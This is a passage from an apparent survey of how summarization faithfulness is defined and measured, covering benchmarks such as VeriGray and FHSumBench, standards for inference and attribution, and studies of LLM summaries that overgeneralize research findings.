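One way around the dispute is to label true additions separately. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, did this with 600 news summaries by BART and a newer model, PEGASUS. Two experienced annotators marked words and phrases that the article did not support. They labelled an addition "world knowledge" if Wikipedia confirmed it and an extrinsic error otherwise, even when they couldn't show that it was false. In a summary about a testimonial match for the footballer Wayne Rooney, they labelled his first name world knowledge and the opposing team, Manchester City, an error. Cao and Wang argue that researchers should evaluate world knowledge differently from other extrinsic content.

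Fleiss' kappa for Cao and Wang's annotators was 0.35 on one set of articles and 0.45 on the other, compared with 0.81 for the entity labels that Cao and colleagues collected. Cao and Wang's task was harder because their annotators had to decide which words to mark as well as how to label them, while Cao and colleagues gave theirs a list of entities to label. Names and dates are also easier to look up than most claims. The higher agreement shows that people can consistently apply a separate label for true additions when someone has already picked out short, checkable items.

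The choice of label can also affect what models write, because developers use such labels in training. Cao and colleagues built a classifier that compares how likely an entity is with and without the source. They trained a summarizer with a penalty for entities classified as untrue, but none for true additions. Compared with ordinary training, one version of this method reduced the share of summary entities that do not appear in the article from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share classified as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. A penalty on all additions would have discouraged the true ones as well.

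The 24.0% figure is uncertain because the same classifier supplied the penalty and measured the result. According to human labels, only 61% of the entities it classified as true additions were correctly classified.

### VeriGray's definitions

Ding and colleagues apply the idea of a separate label to whole sentences in their benchmark, VeriGray. D is the source document, E is knowledge of the world and s is a sentence of the summary. They write D ⊨ s when D logically implies s, and D ⊭ s when it doesn't. E excludes knowledge of language, such as word meanings and grammar, because Ding and colleagues assume that every reader already has it.

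An annotator can apply their definitions in four steps.

1. If the sentence states no fact, label it No-Fact. An example is "Would you like to learn more?"
2. If D implies the sentence, it is faithful. Label it Explicitly-Supported if D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it, and Implicitly-Supported otherwise.
3. If D implies that the sentence is false, label it Contradicting.
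4. If D does neither, look for outside evidence. Label the sentence Out-Dependent if D and E together imply it, and Fabricated if they don't.

If a sentence has more than one reasonable reading, the annotator goes through the steps for each reading. If the readings lead to different labels, the annotator labels the sentence Ambiguous. Ding and colleagues group Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences together as "not sure".

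The definitions give these labels for the earlier news item about the Forth Bridge. Here, ¬s means "s is false", and D ∪ E means D and E combined.

| Summary sentence | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Trains are crossing the Forth Bridge again after a nine-day closure. | D ⊨ s | Explicitly-Supported |
| Engineers kept the bridge shut for nine weeks. | D ⊨ ¬s | Contradicting |
| The bridge first opened in 1890. | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Out-Dependent |
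| The bridge first opened in 1950. | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | Fabricated |

The earlier claim that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times is also Out-Dependent, because linking the green jacket to the tournament requires E.

The green jacket and the opening date differ, however. The golf article reports six Masters wins in words that a golf fan understands, and the summary uses outside knowledge to interpret them. The news item contains nothing about when the bridge opened. Both get the same label because the definition requires only that D and E together imply the sentence, and E can do so alone. The lawyer's complaint about the registration number applies to the opening date but hardly to the green jacket. A reader could reasonably reject added facts and accept interpretations, but the Out-Dependent label doesn't separate them.

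The definitions also assume that D and E never contradict each other. The earlier passage, which states that water has a smell, violates this assumption. D implies that "water is odourless" is false, so the sentence is Contradicting, but E implies that it is true, so it also meets the definition of Out-Dependent. The assumption is reasonable for most news articles, though not for sources with factual mistakes.

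To build VeriGray, Ding and colleagues took documents and summaries from FaithBench and discarded the old labels. They added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, bringing the total to 412. Two annotators searched Bing for outside evidence, and could label a sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable web page, such as a Wikipedia article or a mainstream news report. For an unfaithful sentence, they had to cite evidence from the source and explain their reasoning. The researchers saved the web pages so others could check the labels.

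### GPT-5's error rate under each convention

Across all the models, 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, about 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. GPT-5 had a lower share of unfaithful sentences, about 6%, but 16% of its sentences were labelled "not sure", so its error rate depends heavily on how one counts those.

| Treatment of "not sure" sentences | Calculation | GPT-5's error rate |
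|---|---|---|
| Count them as faithful (lenient) | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Leave them out | 6 / (100 − 16) | 7% |
| Count them as unfaithful (strict) | (6 + 16) / 100 | 22% |

The convention changes GPT-5's error rate by a factor of more than three but doesn't necessarily change how GPT-5 ranks against other models. 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences were unfaithful, as were 32% of Qwen3-8B's. No model had more than 16% of its sentences marked "not sure", so the strict error rate is at most 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 32% and 48% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 ranks between them under either convention, but Qwen3-8B makes more than five times as many errors as GPT-5 under the lenient convention and only about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many under the strict one.

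GPT-5's results also weaken one argument for the strict convention. If nearly all its "not sure" sentences are Out-Dependent, as in the dataset as a whole, then for every unfaithful sentence it wrote more than two that rely on true outside knowledge. A reader who wants only to avoid falsehoods would lose a lot of true material by rejecting both kinds. The results don't affect the argument from the witness statement, which does not depend on additions being false. GPT-5 had also been told to use only the passage.

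### GPT-5 as a detector

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a detector on the same benchmark. For their main comparison, they removed the "not sure" and No-Fact sentences and merged the other labels into faithful and unfaithful. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, which rose to 83.6% when they also gave it relevant text retrieved from web pages.

The published scores imply roughly 300 unfaithful and 1,500 faithful sentences, which makes it possible to estimate what retrieval changed.

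| | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 213 | About 92 |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | About 216 | About 72 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The test also made retrieval easier than it would be in practice, because it used text from the web pages the annotators had already found and saved.

When Ding and colleagues asked for the detailed labels instead, GPT-5 identified few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of the others as faithful. Retrieval made GPT-5 right more often when it used the Out-Dependent label, but didn't help it find more of these sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models don't detect when they are drawing on outside knowledge. A model that has background knowledge about the green jacket may treat the Masters claim as something the article states, as a golf fan might. The balanced accuracy figures don't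 reflect this weakness because they leave out the "not sure" sentences.

### Disputes that the extra label leaves open

Annotators who use VeriGray's labels still have to decide what counts as knowledge of language and what counts as knowledge of the world. In an example from Cao and Wang's paper, a passage quotes a tweet about "a member of the UDR". One summary correctly expands this to "Ulster Defence Regiment", while another incorrectly writes "Ulster Unionist Party (UDR)". The correct expansion is faithful if knowing what an abbreviation stands for is knowledge of language, but Out-Dependent if it is knowledge of Northern Irish history. The same question arises for "wisdom teeth" in place of "third molars", and even for "green jacket", which a dictionary of sporting terms might define.

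The other boundary depends on what annotators can find. A true statement is labelled Out-Dependent if they find a page that confirms it, and probably Fabricated if they don't. Cao and colleagues similarly counted an addition as non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Such rules favour famous subjects, because it is easier to confirm a president's first name than the name of a village café.

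The choice of reference also matters. Qi and colleagues could automatically match only 35.9% of the people, places and organisations in their summaries with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A separate tool that uses Wikipedia found entries for 55.2%. A person with a search engine would do better, but might still miss some.

These two boundaries affect different error rates. Moving a sentence from Out-Dependent to Explicitly-Supported lowers only the strict error rate. If another team decided that half of GPT-5's "not sure" sentences needed only knowledge of language, GPT-5's strict error rate would fall from 22% to 14%, and its lenient rate would stay at 6%. Finding a web page that confirms a supposedly fabricated sentence lowers only the lenient rate.

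Some labels will also be wrong. Ding and colleagues thank a reader who corrected dozens of errors in the dataset. VeriGray's separate category is still useful, because anyone can recalculate the scores under either convention. FaithBench's "benign" label has a similar purpose but a looser definition.

### Can a detector separate true additions from false ones?

Developers who want to allow true additions need a detector that can tell true additions from false ones. Qi and colleagues built FHSumBench to test whether detectors can do this, by inserting a short description after a name in correct news summaries. For example, one version of a summary describes Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom" and another describes it as "a city in America". The benchmark has 501 summaries with a true description, 410 with a false one and 425 with neither.

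The detector had to classify each summary by whether it was faithful and whether it was factual. Qi and colleagues tried several methods with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of summaries in each group that the detector classified correctly.

| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Prompt with three labelled examples | 47.1% | 88.5% | 47.8% |
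| Prompt to think step by step | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% |
| Background facts supplied | 25.0% | 97.3% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o scored very well on false additions, but so did Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model that classified 100% of them correctly by labeling almost every summary a false addition. Qwen2.5-3B was right about only 4.2% of the true additions and 1.2% of the unaltered summaries. GPT-4o's average accuracy across the three groups stayed between 61% and 64% with every method, and changing the method mainly changed which summaries it got wrong.

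The false descriptions were also easy to spot. Qi and colleagues chose them at random from descriptions of other things, so they were often less plausible than a summarizer's own mistakes. Every addition was a phrase placed after a name. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors to see why it did so badly on true additions when it reasoned step by step. In 19, it had judged that the summary contained no hallucination. If that sample is typical, GPT-4o passed about half of all the true additions as faithful. In one case, the summary described Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article didn't mention. GPT-4o called the phrase factual but irrelevant to the main details, then judged the summary both faithful and factual.

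The benchmark marks that answer wrong, but the prompt's wording partly supports it. Qi and colleagues asked whether the summary contained anything that "deviates from or misrepresents the content of the document". A strict reader would count any added fact as a deviation, while a lenient reader would say that Scotland's place in the United Kingdom misrepresents nothing. GPT-4o's low score on true additions therefore reflects both failures to notice them and a more lenient convention than the one behind the gold labels. A fairer prompt would specify how to treat true statements that the source does not contain.

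## When does a reasonable inference count as supported?

A summary can also go beyond its source by drawing a conclusion the source never states, even without bringing in any outside fact. In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, the source reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit before firefighters and paramedics arrived. The summary says the parents "jumped in and pulled him to safety". They may well have jumped in, but they could also have lowered a ladder or reached down from the edge.

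To see how often such problems arise, Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from summaries of council meetings, and two experts made the final decision on each. They found 131 ambiguous sentences. About 38 of these (29%), or 5% of all the sentences, were ambiguous because of an unstated inference.

### From entailment to guesswork

The table lists five possible summaries of the sentence about the boy, from the most cautious to the boldest. The fourth is the real example and the others are invented.

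| Summary sentence | What the reader has to assume |
|---|---|
| The boy's parents got him out of the pit. | Nothing beyond the meaning of "rescued" |
| Someone had called the emergency services. | The crews didn't come across the accident by chance |
| The boy had fallen into the pit. | He didn't climb in, and nobody put him there |
| His parents jumped in and pulled him to safety. | They didn't use a ladder or reach him from the edge |
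| His parents thought he would die before help came. | What the parents were thinking |

Only the first sentence passes the strictest standard, logical entailment, because each of the others could be false even though the source is true.

A looser standard is based on what a typical reader would conclude. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes a definition of this kind by Ido Dagan and colleagues: one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. The second sentence in the table passes this test, and the third probably does. "Jumped in" is harder to place because it depends on how the reader pictures the pit. The last sentence is a guess, since the source is consistent with it but gives little reason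 to believe it.

Researchers draw the line at different points on this scale. Maynez and colleagues counted anything a reader can infer from the source as supported. Zhang and colleagues told their LLM judges to accept only claims that the source directly supports or "trivially" entails, and to mark a sentence unfaithful whenever they were in doubt. Under that rule, only the first sentence is sure to count as supported. They used these judges to look for errors that human annotators had missed, but a sentence that all five LLMs flagged may instead contain a reasonable inference that the original annotators noticed and accepted.

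### The dispute over textual entailment

Dagan and colleagues wrote their definition for a task called recognizing textual entailment, now better known as natural language inference. A system reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. Checking a summary is much the same task, with the source as the first text and the summary as the second.

The definition drew criticism early on. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 that it needed a clearer limit on how much world knowledge a reader may use and a clearer line between entailment and implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without strictly stating. Someone who says "some of the guests left" usually suggests that others stayed, but the sentence would still be true if everyone had left.

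Manning replied in 2006 that researchers shouldn't prescribe which inferences people may draw. He wanted annotation tasks that untrained people find natural, and systems that learn the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In the abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), he described the aim as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes.

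When applied to summaries, a written rule makes labels predictable, but somebody has to write one that covers every case, and it may reject inferences that nearly all readers accept. Ordinary judgement reflects how people understand a summary, but a developer can't tell in advance which inferences will pass. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the choice as one between a definition that may be impractical and one that may be too vague. They report that the field never formally settled the matter but gradually moved towards Manning's position, building large datasets with minimal annotation instructions.

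Manning's approach works best if ordinary readers mostly draw the same conclusions. Otherwise the label depends on who happens to do the labelling.

### Whether more annotators or more context bring agreement

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by collecting far more judgements than usual. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five inference datasets and showed each pair to 50 workers on MTurk. The workers assumed the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was to be true. The ends of the slider meant "definitely not true" and "definitely true", and the middle meant that the first sentence left the question open.

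After removing unreliable workers and those with too few usable ratings, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, because some people use the ends of a slider more often than others.

If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should scatter around a single value in a bell curve, but if readers understand the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should form two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one allowing a single bell curve and the other allowing several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten held-out ratings.

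Most pairs had a single cluster of ratings, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the ratings. The extra clusters generally helped to predict unseen ratings, so they were not accidents of the sample. In one case, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful.

A small panel can easily miss a split like this. Suppose 80% of readers accept an inference and 20% reject it. Three annotators will all agree 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the time, so a benchmark that uses three would count about half of such cases as settled.

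People might disagree because isolated sentences give too little context. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word, such as its opposite. Some workers compared only the two words, others the two sentences, and others a whole paragraph with the altered sentence.

| What workers saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of allowing several clusters |
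|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Workers disagreed more when they had more context. Most who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" thought that neither implied nor excluded the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group thought the two conflicted and a smaller group still thought the question was open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people rely on standard meanings when they have little context, and that more context encourages them to reason about what the writer meant.

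They call this experiment exploratory. Longer texts take more effort, and tired readers give more erratic ratings, but random errors should not produce separate clusters. The advantage of allowing several clusters rose between words and sentences but barely changed between sentences and paragraphs, so the evidence that long passages divide readers into distinct groups is weak. The study also did not test whole documents, which annotators read when they check summaries.

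The study also can't settle the disagreement between Zaenen and Manning, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, and a precise written rule might have led the workers to agree more. It does show that ordinary judgement leaves a sizeable minority of cases unsettled, however many people answer.

### Attribution and the generic hearer

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, also rely on a typical reader's judgment, but ask that reader a more exact question. Under their standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a sentence is attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to the source, [sentence]". The hearer interprets the sentence as of the time it is read, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years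 ago" was false in 2010 and is true now.

AIS allows some inference. A reader must first fill in whatever the sentence leaves to its context, which produces what Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and a chatbot answers "he was 25 years old", the explicature to check is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Suppose the source says that Harrison was born in February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968, but doesn't give his age. The claim still passes, because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

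The words "according to" also help readers distinguish what a text supports from what is likely. A reader may think the boy's parents probably jumped into the pit, yet reject "According to the article, his parents jumped in" because the article doesn't report how they did it.

However, the definition does not specify how confident a generic hearer must be or what that hearer knows. A hearer who needs to be 60% confident will probably accept that the boy had fallen into the pit, while one who needs to be 99% confident may not. The hearer's knowledge matters in one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, where the source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but only someone who knows that these three films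 make up the trilogy can confirm the claim. The inference about the golfer's green jackets also needs an outside fact.

Rashkin and colleagues accept that real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, and that any use of AIS with human judges will suffer from this to some extent. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's clusters make the problem worse, because no single hearer can represent both groups where readers divide into two stable ones.

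One reply is that an idealized hearer does no harm when nearly all real hearers would give the same answer, as was true for most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs. Another is that people can learn to judge as that hearer would. Rashkin and colleagues employed nine full-time annotators and began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items for which the annotators wrote down their reasons. The researchers reviewed the reasons, corrected common mistakes and added recurring difficult cases to the guidelines. They report moderate to high agreement. Ding and colleagues made their annotators pass a quiz on difficult cases before starting.

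Agreement after this kind of training shows that the annotators have learned the same rules, which is what a benchmark needs, but other readers may still understand the summaries differently. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators not to assume anything beyond the text, and to reject a summary that changed even slight details. An annotator who follows those instructions will reject "jumped in", even if a typical reader would accept it.

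A better reply is to record annotators' disagreement. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each item and used the majority answer for simplicity, but they suggest that others could separate unanimous cases from divided ones. A generic hearer's judgment would then settle only the cases on which real hearers agree.

### Circumstantial inference in conversations

Conversations invite inference because speakers leave out what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) gives an example in which Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. She says she can't and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither of them says that he is, but if they are his parents, they would have no reason to.

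Ramprasad and colleagues use the term "circumstantial inference" for a conclusion that the model draws from circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. They classify it as an error, though they argue it may be reasonable in everyday conversation. They think it matters more when a model summarizes a medical appointment and infers from talk of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

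The strength of the evidence varies within the category. In another example, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. "Honey" would suit a son or a partner just as well, so this inference has much weaker support than the one about Johnny. A rule that accepts or rejects the whole category will treat the two alike.

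To measure how common such inferences are, Ramprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller LLM, summarize conversations from two datasets. Two linguists marked passages that conflicted with the conversation or lacked evidence in it. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences. One of the researchers then sorted the errors by type, along with errors that earlier studies had marked in summaries by BART, the older model.

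Circumstantial inference accounted for about 38% of the errors in the two LLMs' summaries, but only 1% of those in BART's. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up 17% of the LLMs' errors and more than half of the older models' errors. Only one person classified the errors, so nobody knows how well two people would agree. Both LLMs date from 2023, and newer models may make circumstantial inferences more or less often.

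Even so, the labelling convention can affect a comparison between models. Ramprasad and colleagues found at least one error in more than 30% of the LLMs' summaries. If 30% had exactly one error each, accepting circumstantial inferences as supported would reduce that share to about 19%, while BART's error rate would hardly change.

Ramprasad and colleagues also tested detectors, counting circumstantial inference as an error. Some older detectors, which generate questions or use natural language inference, scored between 40% and 51% balanced accuracy, about the same as guessing or worse. ChatGPT did better with each of three methods. The scores below are for prompts without worked examples.

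| Method | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| List unsupported passages, then check each | 73.5% | 63.9% |
| The same, with a separate prompt for each type of error | 73.8% | 68.0% |

ChatGPT scored lower on the LLMs' summaries with every method. But different teams labelled the two sets, so some of the difference may come from the labelling.

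Comparing methods on the same summaries avoids that problem. Separate prompts for each type of error added 4.1 points on the LLMs' summaries but only 0.3 on the older models'. One of those prompts is for finding circumstantial inferences and includes a definition of them. The yes-or-no prompt requires only that the conversation support everything in the summary, without specifying whether an inference like "their son" counts as supported. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving ChatGPT the convention that the labels follow.

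Suppose that of 100 summaries, 70 have no disputed content, 11 have a circumstantial inference as their only disputed content, and 19 contain some other error. Two hypothetical detectors each pass 65 of the 70 and catch 15 of the 19. They differ only on the 11 with inferences, of which the lenient detector flags 2 and the strict one flags 10.

| | Balanced accuracy if the inferences are errors | Balanced accuracy if they are acceptable |
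|---|---|---|
| Lenient detector | 74.8% | 85.2% |
| Strict detector | 88.1% | 80.2% |

The strict detector scores 13 points higher under one convention and 5 points lower under the other, although both detectors find the remaining errors equally well.

### Rewriting ambiguous claims about stories

Fiction writers often leave things ambiguous on purpose. At the end of the film *Inception*, the main character spins a top that will fall if he is in the real world and keep spinning if he is in a dream. The credits roll before the audience finds out. A summary that says the top is about to fall settles a question the film leaves open.

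Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the title of *Is the Top Still Spinning?* from this example. They ask how much an editor would have to change such a claim to make it unambiguous, instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful. An LLM reads the story and one sentence of the summary. If it finds an ambiguity or an unfaithful detail, it rewrites the sentence and explains the changes. Otherwise, it repeats the sentence word for word. In one case, a summary describes an abduction by aliens, but the story mentions only strange figures, so the rewrite uses the story's wording.

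The Ambiguity Rewrite Metric (ARM) labels a sentence ambiguous if the LLM changed it at all. The number of changed words and the number of points in the explanation indicate how much was wrong with the sentence.

Subbiah and colleagues used the stories and summaries from StorySumm. Two of them read the annotators' disagreements and identified four sources of ambiguity:

- wording that overlaps with the story's but could mean something else;
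- a minor detail that the summary assumes;
- a missing step in how one event caused another;
- an explicit statement of something the author left open.

Loose wording was the most common source of ambiguity and explicit interpretation the least common, so the summarizers introduced most of the ambiguity themselves. People also introduce ambiguity when they summarize. When graduate students summarized 15 of the stories, all three annotators agreed on 76% of the sentences, compared with 73% for the LLMs' summaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

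In the main test, three annotators judged either an original sentence or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrite of it. The published percentages imply a small sample of about 44 originals and 47 rewrites.

| | Originals | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| At least two called the sentence faithful | 20.5% | 89.4% |

Subbiah and colleagues take the 21-point rise in agreement as a sign that the rewrites are less subjective. But the share of sentences that a majority called faithful also rose, by 69 points, and that alone can raise agreement. Suppose three annotators ignored the content and each called a random 30% of the originals and 83% of the rewrites faithful. All three would agree on 37% of the originals and 58% of the rewrites, nearly the same rates as the real annotators.

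Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. If the annotators had only two labels, Fleiss' kappa would be between −0.05 and 0.13 for the originals and between 0.03 and 0.24 for the rewrites, based on the percentages. Kappa may have been higher for the rewrites, but the published figures do not establish that.

The annotators preferred the rewrites 77% of the time and found few mistakes in the explanations. The method therefore seems useful for editing summaries, which is a different task from judging them. If an LLM changes "jumped in and pulled him to safety" to "rescued him from the pit", everyone can agree that the new sentence is faithful without deciding whether the old one was.

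ARM judges the original summary by whether the LLM changed it. This is a strict standard for faithfulness, because a defensible interpretation counts against the summary just as an outright error does. The size of the edit doesn't reliably separate the two. Correcting "nine weeks" to "nine days" in the summary about the Forth Bridge fixes a plain error by changing one word, while spelling out a harmless ambiguity might take a whole clause.

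The verdict also depends on the LLM's own judgement. Claude's rewrites detected ambiguous sentences with a balanced accuracy of 69.2% against the researchers' labels, compared with 66.2% when Subbiah and colleagues gave it a few examples and asked whether a sentence was objective. But the rewrites had a lower macro F1, 0.53 compared with 0.62. Together, these scores suggest that Claude often rewrote sentences the researchers considered clear.

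## Can a summary be unfaithful if every sentence in it is supported?

A summary can mislead even when it adds no facts and draws no new conclusions. Koupaee and colleagues give an example about medical cannabis. The source says there is good evidence that the drug helps with chronic pain, multiple sclerosis, anxiety and nausea from chemotherapy, but "limited or no convincing evidence that it works" for other conditions, such as depression, headaches and epilepsy. The summary mentions a study that found a million people in the UK rely on the drug, then adds that "there is limited or no convincing evidence that it works".

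The summary repeats the source's words but attaches them to the wrong claim, so that words the source applies to a few conditions seem to apply to the drug as a whole. Koupaee and colleagues call the sentence ambiguous because a reader could connect the words with either set of conditions. Context problems like this one made up 34% of the ambiguous sentences in their council-meeting data, slightly more than unstated inferences did.

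### Errors inside a sentence and errors of the whole summary

The invented examples below, about the Forth Bridge, show seven ways to change what a reader takes away.

| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | Salt spray may have caused the crack. | Salt spray caused the crack. |
| Dropped condition | Trains can cross at full speed if the wind stays below 50 mph. | Trains can cross at full speed. |
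| Widened finding | Engineers found rust on 3 of the 12 plates they tested. | The bridge's plates are rusty. |
| "After" read as "because of" | The bridge closed on 2 May. The chief engineer retired on 9 May, as she had planned since January. | The chief engineer left after the bridge closed. |
| Separate points joined | The repair cost £2 million. The operator will raise fares to pay for new trains. | The repair cost £2 million, and the operator will raise fares. |
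| Minor point put first | Nine paragraphs about the repair, then one about a passenger who lost his hat. | A passenger lost his hat as the bridge reopened. Engineers had replaced a cracked plate. |
| Balancing point left out | Inspectors called the repair sound but warned that other plates could crack within a year. | Inspectors called the repair sound. |

The first three change a sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. If salt spray is only a possible cause of the crack, the statement that it caused the crack could be false. A detector that compares each sentence with the source can in principle catch this, and some judges explicitly check for it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist with six questions about certainty, one of which is whether the summary omits words such as "may" or "suggests". The cannabis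 sentence also belongs in this group if it is read as being about the drug as a whole.

The sentences about the chief engineer and the fares are true whenever the source is true. They mislead through implicature, because readers expect a writer to have a reason for mentioning two events together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limit of logical checks, since a claim can follow from the evidence and still lead readers to infer too much. Splitting a sentence into separate claims can make the problem harder to see, because the misleading word "after" is lost when a detector checks "the chief engineer left" and "the bridge closed" separately.

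The last two changes show up only in the summary as a whole. No sentence about the hat or the inspectors is wrong, so a detector that checks one sentence at a time will pass them all. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect.

### Summaries made entirely of copied text

Some older systems write summaries by copying sentences or clauses from the source. These summaries are a useful test because copying a whole sentence can't invent a name or drop a hedge. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 such summaries, which 16 systems produced from 100 news articles.

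One article reports that most climbers who attempt Mount Everest fail to reach the top but leave thousands of pounds of trash behind. It then says "That's why" a group from the Indian army plans to go up and collect some of it. One system copied the statement about failed climbs and the army's plan but left out the trash, so its summary implies that the army is going because most climbers fail. Another system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which implies that the cleaning killed them.

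The annotators found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A word such as "that" or "he" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connection between statements is wrong | 1.1% |
| A connection is incomplete, such as a "but" with nothing before it | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in another way, such as by a biased selection | 4.9% |

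Zhang, Wan and Bansal count only the wrong references and wrong connections as failures of entailment, and together these affect at most 5.0% of the summaries. The choice of definition therefore changes the error rate by a factor of at least six. Suppose a detector flagged exactly the summaries that the source doesn't entail. Its balanced accuracy would be 100% under the narrow definition but at most (16.5 + 100) / 2 = 58.2% under the broad one, because it would catch at most 80 of the 485 flawed summaries, or 16.5%.

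These rates don't apply to modern LLMs, which rarely copy whole sentences, but LLMs can also join facts wrongly. In a case study from *LOOMSUM* (2026), a method for summarizing reports that contain tables, a competing method recovered several of the main financial indicators but wrongly linked a rise in revenue to low interest rates. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents MontageLie, a benchmark for such errors. Its texts, which GPT-4o mini created from summaries of television episodes and books, keep the individual claims correct but get the overall story wrong.

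### Overgeneralized summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often LLMs widen a study's findings. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs, mostly of abstracts from leading journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*. Two coders marked a text as broad if it presented a result in at least one of three ways:

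- as a statement about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- in the present tense;
- as a recommendation.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them as a check. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. The summary omits the dose, the comparison and the time period, and adds a claim about safety that isn't in the abstract's conclusion.

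The table shows results for the six newer models on 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 were already broad. The last two columns show how many of the other 80 became broad in the summary.

| Model | Broad summaries out of 100 | Narrow abstracts made broad, simple prompt | Narrow abstracts made broad, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
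| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 of 80 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 of 80 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are the share of summaries that were broad minus the share of source texts that were broad. With the simple prompt, for example, 20 of 100 abstracts were broad and 46 of DeepSeek's summaries of them were, which gives 26%. But DeepSeek widened 29 of the 80 abstracts that were not already broad, or 36%.

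Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The LLM summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate than these experts, might not have done better than the models.

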